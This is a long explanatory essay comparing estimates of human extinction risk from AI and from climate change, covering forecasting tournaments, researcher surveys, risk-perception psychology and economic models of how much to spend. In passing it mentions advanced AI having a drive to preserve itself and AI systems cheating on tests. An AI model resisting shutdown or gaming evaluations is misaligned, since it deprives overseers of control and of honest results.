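None of these panels gave separate extinction estimates for both threats, so the case for ranking AI higher rests on Ord's judgement and on comparisons between panels. Ord said that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he was three times too high on AI and three times too low on climate change, AI would still be about ten times riskier. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know such probabilities to within a factor of three. The panels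 are not a fully independent check on his estimates, because some of Good Judgment's forecasters used his framework to explain their answers.

### How climate scientists arrive at a range

Most published ranges for climate change describe warming, and other scientists can check much of the work behind them. For example, several research groups average thermometer readings from land and sea, and they agree that 2010–2019 was about 1.06°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Modellers simulate the same period with and without human influence. When they include only natural causes, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, the temperature hardly changes. In 2021 the IPCC concluded that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.8–1.3°C, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

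Climate projections come from dozens of teams that run their models on the same emissions path and get somewhat different results. The spread isn't itself a probability, because the teams share methods and may share mistakes. In 2013 the IPCC therefore called the range that covered 90% of the model results only "likely". In 2021 it also adjusted the projections to fit observed warming, because some of the newer models overestimated warming.

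Experts use judgement here to adjust a calculated range for something that people will later measure. Nobody has a model that turns 3°C or 6°C of warming into a probability that everyone dies.

### How people arrive at a probability of extinction

One member of Good Judgment's panel showed the whole calculation. The forecaster guessed the chance of extinction by 2100 from each of six causes, then guessed in what share of those cases climate change would be a necessary part of the story:

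| Cause | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Share that needs climate change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown causes | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Total | | | 0.048% |

This person therefore considered AI about 20 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction. The arithmetic is sound, but all 12 of its inputs are guesses. Others on the panel relied on weaker reasoning. Some thought people would probably live on more than one planet by 2100, and one worried that warming might turn the Earth into another Venus, which climate scientists consider nearly impossible.

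Joe Carlsmith estimated AI risk in a similar way. He gave a probability to each of the six claims in his argument, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

P = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That was his estimate in 2021 of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10%. Small changes in the numbers he multiplied make a large difference to the product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 2%. Setting out the steps lets a critic say which number is wrong, though it doesn't make the result accurate.

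Survey respondents usually give only a final figure, and the wording of the question can change it considerably. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to result from people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an even larger effect in the same survey. The median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 69 years earlier than the date for full automation of all jobs, although the two should arrive at about the same time.

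The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% between the last two surveys overstates how much more worried researchers became. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in the 2024 survey, with the three versions of the question combined, only 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If a few of those had answered slightly lower, the median would have been lower too, perhaps by several points. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

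It is also unclear how well the surveys represent AI researchers. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. According to Portfolio, the surveys probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Her team found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but doesn't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

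Self-selection can greatly change the estimate. When organisers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5%. Asking more respondents helps only if they have different information. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Those models learned from human writing, including many people's estimates of AI risk, so their 10% adds almost no evidence to the researchers' 10%.

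### How the tournament's forecasters have fared

The tournament's organisers wanted careful answers, but a correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards. They instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called *reciprocal scoring*, and hoped that everyone would expect the others to aim for the truth. Participants also explained their reasoning and debated in teams. Those who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 3% among all the AI experts and 0.24% among the top fifth of them. But that top fifth was only five people, and the superforecasters may have scored well because many already knew one another's views.

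By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

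Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did on both subjects, so their forecasts were less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

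Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and most individuals did worse than a simple rule predicting no change. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction risk, so the results don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate.

The underestimates of AI progress give some reason to raise the lower figure for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had put that risk at 0.225% raised it to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. People who underestimated AI progress probably also underestimated the chance that it will arrive by then. Even so, 1% is well below most of the experts' figures, and the errors about hydrogen and carbon removal are very little evidence about whether warming could kill everyone.

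### Why AI experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts it near zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find out why such views differ. Their opinions clustered into two outlooks. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and tend to agree that we could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others expect advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

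The experts who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with the ideas behind the warnings. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term *instrumental convergence* at least fairly well. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

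Some people may worry less about AI because they know less about it, but the survey is weak evidence for this. The correlations were small, at most 0.3 where 1 is a perfect correlation. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Most of the ten safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents read a short article, which in most cases argued for taking the dangers of technology seriously, and their views hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause, the article ought to have had more effect, although one short article is a modest test.

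The tournament's participants had months to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. A later study by the same institute traced much of the disagreement to broader differences in worldview. If that is right, more debate about AI may not bring the estimates much closer together.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases or a tested theory. For asteroids they have both, because astronomers can work out from the many small impacts how often large ones happen, and physicists can calculate how much dust an impact would raise. For AI they have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a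 quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

A forecaster's record can't settle who is right either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly overstates the probability of every very rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answered different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling them apart by a common scoring rule. If both answered the same questions, perhaps 100,000 would be enough, on a rough calculation, but the tournament had only 172.

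They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Their main objection is political. They argue that a guess can't justify government restrictions on what people can build, because a government owes the people it restricts reasons they could accept.

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of how AI might cause extinction, wrote in Scientific American that his team doubted the value of such predictions for policy. In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he says the predictions are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

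The best reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a judgement. If it lets companies build ever more capable systems, it is acting as though the risk were acceptably low, which is also a guess. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this objection because they say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which is itself a claim about probabilities. They had already argued in the essay that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. But companies that may be endangering everyone could also owe the public a justification, and forecasting can't settle who bears the burden of proof.

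This reply supports publishing a wide range along with the reasoning behind it, as the tournament's organisers did, but it doesn't justify the precise numbers. Hinton took a similar position in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk but that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. Carlsmith's method also answers part of Vermeer's complaint about prophecy, because it gives critics six separate claims to dispute.

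Another reader pointed out that people who estimate AI risk seldom say what precautions they assume, a problem the range can't fix. Climate scientists can project warming under current policies and under stricter ones because burning fuel and cutting emissions are fairly separate activities. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable partly to sell them, so a future without precautions is hard to describe. Ord allows for people taking the risk seriously in his estimate of one in ten, while Williams's estimate of 70% is based on the assumption that they don't. Neither figure shows how much difference regulation would make, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to regulate.

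### Consensus on warming and on extinction

Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and a 2021 review of the research put that agreement above 99%. They have reached no such agreement that warming could cause extinction, and hardly any of them have published a probability. So when people dismiss AI risk on the ground that climate scientists agree and AI researchers do not, as they sometimes do, they are citing an agreement that doesn't cover extinction. Climate scientists don't even agree closely on how much warming to expect. When the Guardian surveyed 380 IPCC authors in 2024, almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C this century, and almost half expected at least 3°C.

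Agreement that humans cause warming should be compared with agreement that AI systems are becoming more capable, which almost nobody in the field disputes. Many AI researchers also accept that the danger deserves attention. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstated them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. None of this amounts to a consensus that AI will kill everyone, or even that it could.

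Estimates of extinction risk vary more widely for AI than for climate change. Most of Good Judgment's panel thought extinction from climate change extremely unlikely and disagreed about how small the probability was. Estimates for AI run from near zero to 99%. Lack of consensus is therefore a poor reason to treat the two threats as equally likely.

### What scientific bodies can certify

The IPCC assembles scientists to assess published research rather than conduct new research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. For its 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications. The report's statement that human influence on the climate is "unequivocal" is credible partly because oil-exporting countries accepted the wording.

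The IPCC gives a probability only when it thinks the evidence is good enough, so it would be unlikely to put one on extinction from either threat. It can still warn of a danger without one. Its 2021 report said that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets break up. The report labelled this projection "low confidence" and gave no probability for it.

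The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs it. About 30 countries nominated advisers, but the experts who write the report have the final say over the text. This lets them write more freely than the IPCC, though a government that dislikes a finding can more easily disown it. They can confirm how well AI systems perform in tests, which safeguards have failed, and what experts disagree about. The first full report, published in January 2025, described expert views on loss of control that ranged from implausible to likely, and didn't choose between them.

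In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. Its job is to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy. Its reports may carry more weight with countries that had little part in Bengio's report, but its members will face the same lack of evidence about superintelligence. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which rules out some of the weapons that feature in many accounts of how AI could cause extinction.

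Both AI bodies have to work faster than the IPCC, which takes five to seven years to produce each round of reports. Bengio's team therefore publishes updates between its main reports. The AI Impacts survey shows how quickly the evidence ages. Researchers answered it long before the attack on Hugging Face, and their answers were already 21 months old when the results came out.

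## How people weigh familiar and unfamiliar risks

Most people form their opinions about AI or climate change from headlines, conversations and their own experience rather than by studying probability estimates. Psychologists have studied for half a century how these influences lead to fear or indifference, and both sides of the AI debate draw on this research. Sceptics say that people fear AI because it is new and strange, while people who are worried about AI say that everyone else feels safe only because nothing terrible has happened yet.

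### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues wanted to know why the American public feared nuclear power much more than engineers did. They asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge how risky 30 things were, including bicycles, surgery, X-rays and nuclear power. Participants also scored each one on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.

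Scores on some of the scales rose and fell together. For instance, hazards that seemed hard to control usually also seemed likely to kill. The psychologists used *factor analysis*, a statistical method that combines scales whose scores move together into a single dimension. Two dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards. One was *dread*, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. The other was the *unknown*, which is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) maps 81 hazards along these two dimensions.

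Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. The students and the League's members both ranked it riskiest of the 30 hazards, but a group of professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals' rankings roughly followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while the public's followed dread and deadliness. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but they worried the public much less.

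Hammitt's explanation of the fear of AI fits this research closely. He told Broad and Metz that AI "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control", which would put it high on both dimensions. Climate change is harder to place. It is slow and no individual can control it, but it has been in the news for nearly 40 years, and its causes include activities that hardly anyone dreads, such as driving and heating a house.

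More recent work suggests that the two dimensions are less distinct than they appear on Slovic's map. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on nine similar scales. Two dimensions again accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but dread alone accounted for most of that, and the second dimension explained barely more than the third. Dread correlated with the scales for how new and how well known a risk is at least as strongly as the second dimension did. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covers COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, reports that control and voluntariness sometimes formed a separate dimension. These results make it hard to say how much of the concern about AI comes from its novelty and how much from its seeming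 uncontrollable or deadly.

If people fear AI because it is new, that fear should fade as they get used to it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized than general and climate science* compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025. Views of AI scientists did not improve, although more people were using AI in 2025. Respondents also viewed AI science more negatively than climate science, and their greatest worry was that AI would have unintended consequences. People may need more than a year to get used to a technology, but the result is evidence against novelty being the only reason for their concern.

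People also tend to think that useful technologies are safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (2024) notes that psychologists have consistently found this pattern in fields from nuclear energy to genetically modified food. In the paper's survey, when members of the public judged AI's overall value, they gave its risks about half as much weight as its benefits, while academic AI experts gave the risks about a third as much. The experts may know more, but people who have built a career on a technology may also be slow to see danger in it.

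### What experience teaches about rare disasters

People who learn about a risk from experience often give rare disasters too little weight. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), illustrate this with the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the injection, and decide against it. Their doctor knows the same figure but also remembers many vaccinated children who were fine.

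To test whether the source of information matters, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, choices between two options that paid real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click on a button showed them one possible result. They could click as often as they liked before deciding which button to play for money. There were six choices in all, and each student faced three. These are half of them:

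| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Certain win of 3 points | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Certain win of 3 points | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Certain loss of 3 points | 36% | 72% |

The choice in the last row most resembles a warning of disaster. The gamble is slightly worse than the certain loss, because a 10% chance of losing 32 points means an average loss of 3.2 points. Most students who had read the odds accepted the certain loss, but most of those who had sampled took the gamble. Across all six choices, the share of students who picked the option with the better average result differed by 36 percentage points between the two groups.

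Sampling misled the students partly because they stopped early. They typically clicked about seven times on each button, and the chance of missing a 10% event seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%. In the last choice, 12 students saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The results in the second half of their samples predicted 75% of their decisions, compared with 59% for the first half.

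Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that the students had judged soundly from unrepresentative samples, since someone who has never seen a large loss has no reason to fear one. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters little for how people judge extinction risk, because nobody has experienced human extinction.

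Even people who know the odds may soon start to neglect a rare risk. In a later experiment, participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to accept the certain loss at first, but preferred the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. Governments might behave similarly if they paid for precautions against AI every year and nothing terrible happened.

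### Why warming caused so little alarm

Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, applied this research to the climate in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argues that people become alarmed through either experience or statistics, and that neither was alarming them about global warming. In much of the world, serious damage from warming was still too rare for people to notice, even farmers or fishermen. They could learn about it from statistics, but she thinks figures seldom produce the fear that makes people act.

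The name of a risk can influence people's fear more than statistics do. People find reports of "mad cow disease" more frightening than reports that use the illness's scientific name. Distance in time also weakens fear, because people imagine a flood 50 years away vaguely and a hurricane due tomorrow in detail. Acting on climate change requires them to give up something definite now to prevent something vague. Weber suggests that climate scientists were more worried partly because they had seen the changes themselves while working in places such as the Arctic.

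According to the paper's full title, warming does not scare us "yet", and people have since had more experience of it. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* describes an analysis of survey data from more than 140 countries, in which people who had lived through climate hazards tended to see climate change as a greater risk. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) reports that three in four adults worldwide now call climate change a very or somewhat serious threat to their country, the highest share the foundation's poll has recorded. This is roughly what we would expect from Weber's argument, though other things have also changed since 2006.

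Extinction by AI is even harder to learn about from experience than warming was in 2006. Most people experience AI as a chatbot that answers their questions. In a survey of Americans by Anthropic (2026), 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all, and 46% of daily users feared becoming unable to think without AI, compared with 62% of non-users. Frequent users may have become calmer because they have seen so many uneventful results, like the students at the Technion. They may also have learned what AI can't do, or have been optimistic before they started using it.

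People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *availability heuristic* in 1973. Most people guess that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to think of by their first letter.

This heuristic can make either threat seem larger. A heatwave reminds people of climate change, and a week of headlines about Jacob Coxon's resignation reminds them of rogue AI. It can also make extinction seem impossible, because nobody can remember an example. Films about killer robots supply imaginary examples, which may make the danger easier to picture but also easier to dismiss as fiction.

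### How much weight a stated probability carries

People who read the odds tend to make the opposite mistake and give rare events too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman's *prospect theory* describes this by supposing that people multiply the value of each possible outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. In 1992 they proposed this formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

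Here p is the stated probability, and δ is a number that they estimated from people's choices. If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For losses they estimated δ at 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 45% |
| 9 in 10 | 77% |

People therefore treat losses with a probability below about 38% as more likely than they are, and more probable losses as less likely. The exaggeration is greatest for the smallest probabilities. The formula multiplies a probability of one in 1,000 by about eight, but one in ten by less than two.

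These are Ord's estimates for climate change and AI. On his figures, AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, but someone who weighted the probabilities this way would treat it as only about 20 times as likely. Sceptics who say that people exaggerate small probabilities of an AI disaster may be right, but anyone who does so would exaggerate the smaller probability of a climate disaster proportionally far more.

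Applying the formula to extinction is an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman derived it from 25 graduate students' choices about sums of money, with probabilities no lower than 1%. They had warned in 1979 that people are erratic about very unlikely events, ignoring some and exaggerating others. The formula also assumes that people accept the stated odds, which hardly anyone does for AI. It describes how people act on a probability rather than how they estimate one, so it gives no reason to adjust Hubinger's 10% up or down.

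### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

People differ in how likely a disaster seems to them, and in how much worse they think it would be for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die. Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied the second judgment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. About 2,500 people in Britain and the United States compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone.

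Most people agreed that everyone dying was the worst outcome. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. In the basic version of the question, fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him.

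More than 40% chose the final step when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a clear majority chose it when the survivors would build an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the deaths and suffering in the catastrophe itself and think little about what would follow.

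This isn't necessarily a mistake. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only those deaths is right to think the first step is worse. Whether to count people who would never be born is an ethical question. Someone who doesn't count them has less reason to care that warming would probably leave survivors. They could accept that AI is more likely to cause extinction and still fear climate change more, because they think it is more likely to kill billions.

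### Opinion polls on AI and the climate

A rogue superintelligence came last among people's worries about AI in Anthropic's survey. It should have been near the top if people feared whatever is new, uncontrollable and deadly. YouGov, a polling company, questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

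The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that only 27% of respondents were worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation. The most common worries were job loss (64%), losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). People were also more worried about criminals, terrorists and governments misusing AI than about AI acting against its makers' intentions.

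Anthropic observes that the most common fears all have precedents. Machines had already replaced workers, smartphones had made people dependent, and social media had spread false stories. Respondents therefore worried more about familiar kinds of harm than about the unfamiliar one, the opposite of what Hammitt's remark would suggest. He could reply that he was comparing AI with other risks, not comparing different harms from AI. The survey was also done months before the attack on Hugging Face and the panic of September 2026, so the 27% may have risen since. The 27% is also compatible with David Shor's finding that most voters think AI might threaten humanity's survival, since people can believe a disaster is possible without worrying about it.

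Polls that put AI and climate change in the same question are harder to find. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, respondents were asked whether climate change, nuclear war, a pandemic, AI or a deadly asteroid concerned them most as a threat to all of humanity. The largest group chose nuclear war. People have lived with that threat for some 80 years without getting used to it, which suggests that dread affects people's concern more than novelty does. But because respondents chose only one threat, their answers don't show how worried they were about the others.

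Some concern about climate change and AI may come from a general belief that the world will end soon, rather than from anything specific to either threat. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random, including environmental threats and technological ones such as unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures such as martial law. People who expected a god to end the world were less willing to support such measures. Billet's team deliberately recruited people of different religions, so the one-in-three figure may not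 hold for the whole country.

Political party seems to affect concern about climate change more than concern about AI. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 American adults about threats to the United States, Democrats were more concerned about climate change than Republicans were. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried about losing jobs to AI.

The three in four who call climate change a serious threat are hard to compare with the 27% who worry about rogue AI, because people could call climate change a threat to their country over floods or failed harvests, whereas the 27% refers to one extreme scenario. An early American survey had a similar problem. GovAI's *Appendix B* defines the survey's term "global risk" as something that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population, and a bad recession might do that. None of these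 polls asked how likely each threat was to cause human extinction.

### Whether bias can explain belief in either threat

A sceptic could use this research to explain most of the fear of AI. The technology is new and seems uncontrollable, films have made a machine revolt easy to picture, and people who read that a disaster has a 10% chance may act as if it were 17%. Someone who fears AI could explain other people's indifference just as easily. Nobody has experienced human extinction, daily use of AI is uneventful, and the danger sounds abstract. Neither explanation requires knowledge of how AI systems work, so neither can show whether the fear is justified.

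Hertwig and colleagues set the odds in their experiment, so they could tell that students were giving rare events the wrong weight. Nobody can check how people weigh the risk of extinction from AI or from warming in this way, because the true odds are unknown.

Novelty is also a poor explanation for the specialists' fears. According to Broad and Metz, many AI executives and researchers believed in the danger before the technology had shown its power. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas were developing there, says that too many of them "interpret all events in light of this story". He is describing confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports an existing belief, and he may be right about some of them. But Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that until recently he had thought such powerful AI was 30 to 50 years away. Confirmation bias can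 also affect sceptics who have long expected AI to disappoint.

Specialists disagree partly because they have seen different things. A doctor who has watched thousands of vaccinations go well is right to feel reassured, and a climate scientist who has watched the ice retreat is right to be alarmed. An engineer who uses AI every day without trouble and a researcher who studies how it cheats on tests have also seen different things, but neither has any experience of a superintelligence.

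Someone who discounts the public's fear of AI because of these biases should rely on the other evidence, which may support a high or low estimate of the risk. The same applies to public calm. When Weber was writing in 2006, the planet was warming even though most people felt little alarm about it.

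## Setting priorities when the probabilities are disputed

Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI risk and on climate change before everyone agrees on the probability of extinction. The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to compare *expected losses*, multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by how bad it would be. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100.

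Suppose Anna and Ben agree that heat from global warming will kill 200,000 people a year for the next century, or 20 million in all. They disagree about how likely AI is to kill all eight billion people in that time.

| | Probability that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths from AI | Expected deaths from warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 in 10 | 800 million | 20 million |
| Ben | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 20 million |

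Anna should consider AI 40 times worse than warming, and Ben should consider warming 250 times worse than AI. The two threats would be equal at a probability of one in 400. Anna and Ben care about the same things and both do the arithmetic correctly, so they rank the threats differently only because they disagree about the probability.

### What the next dollar buys

To decide where to spend its money, a government needs to know how much harm an extra billion dollars would prevent, and it couldn't learn that from even a correct ranking of the risks.

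Suppose Anna is right about the danger, but nobody has a good idea of how to control a superintelligence. Another billion dollars of research might lower the risk only from 10% to 9.9999%, which would save 8,000 lives on average. If spending the same billion on heat warnings and clean power would save 20,000, Anna should spend it on the climate.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the risk from AI is one in 1,000, so its expected death toll of eight million is less than half that of warming. If hardly anyone has worked on the problem, the first billion dollars might remove a hundredth of the risk and save 80,000 lives. AI would then be the better use of the money, although it is the smaller threat. (All these effects are invented.)

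The size of a risk still limits what spending on it can achieve. On Ben's estimate, eliminating the danger from AI would save only 80,000 lives, so no programme to reduce it could save more.

People who put climate first because its remedies already exist have a good argument about where to spend the next dollar. But solar panels are now so cheap that companies would build many without public money, so an extra public dollar may achieve less than the success of solar suggests.

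### Jones's estimate of what to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, has tried to use this reasoning to set a budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response, though he concedes that this may not have been the right amount.

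When American agencies judge safety rules, they value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones expresses the best share of output to spend, s, like this:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 today. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.01, a cautious guess, and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

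In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years, and that no amount of money could remove half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the rest. He ignores future generations and any benefits from AI. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, or about $13,400 per American per year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

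| Change to the main case | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Counting one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

The gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes mostly from effectiveness, η, which works out at 0.275 in the main case, more than 27 times the cautious guess. Nobody has measured η, so the 15.8% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Jones also ran the model ten million times with varying assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average answer was 8.1%, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say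 exactly what the right number was.

The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Anna and Ben. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, and at that level the model's optimal spending is zero. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far above anything in the table. The zero shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because any unusually cheap and effective precautions are worth buying even when the risk is too low to justify a large programme.

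Jones says economists could apply the same method to climate change. Under that method, Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 per century would justify no spending to prevent extinction by warming. The main reason to cut emissions is the harm that warming does short of extinction.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on the worst outcomes

Economists often judge climate policy by *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a policy's total expected costs with its total expected benefits. Many of them left out the worst outcomes because these seemed unlikely. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that those outcomes could determine the result of the analysis.

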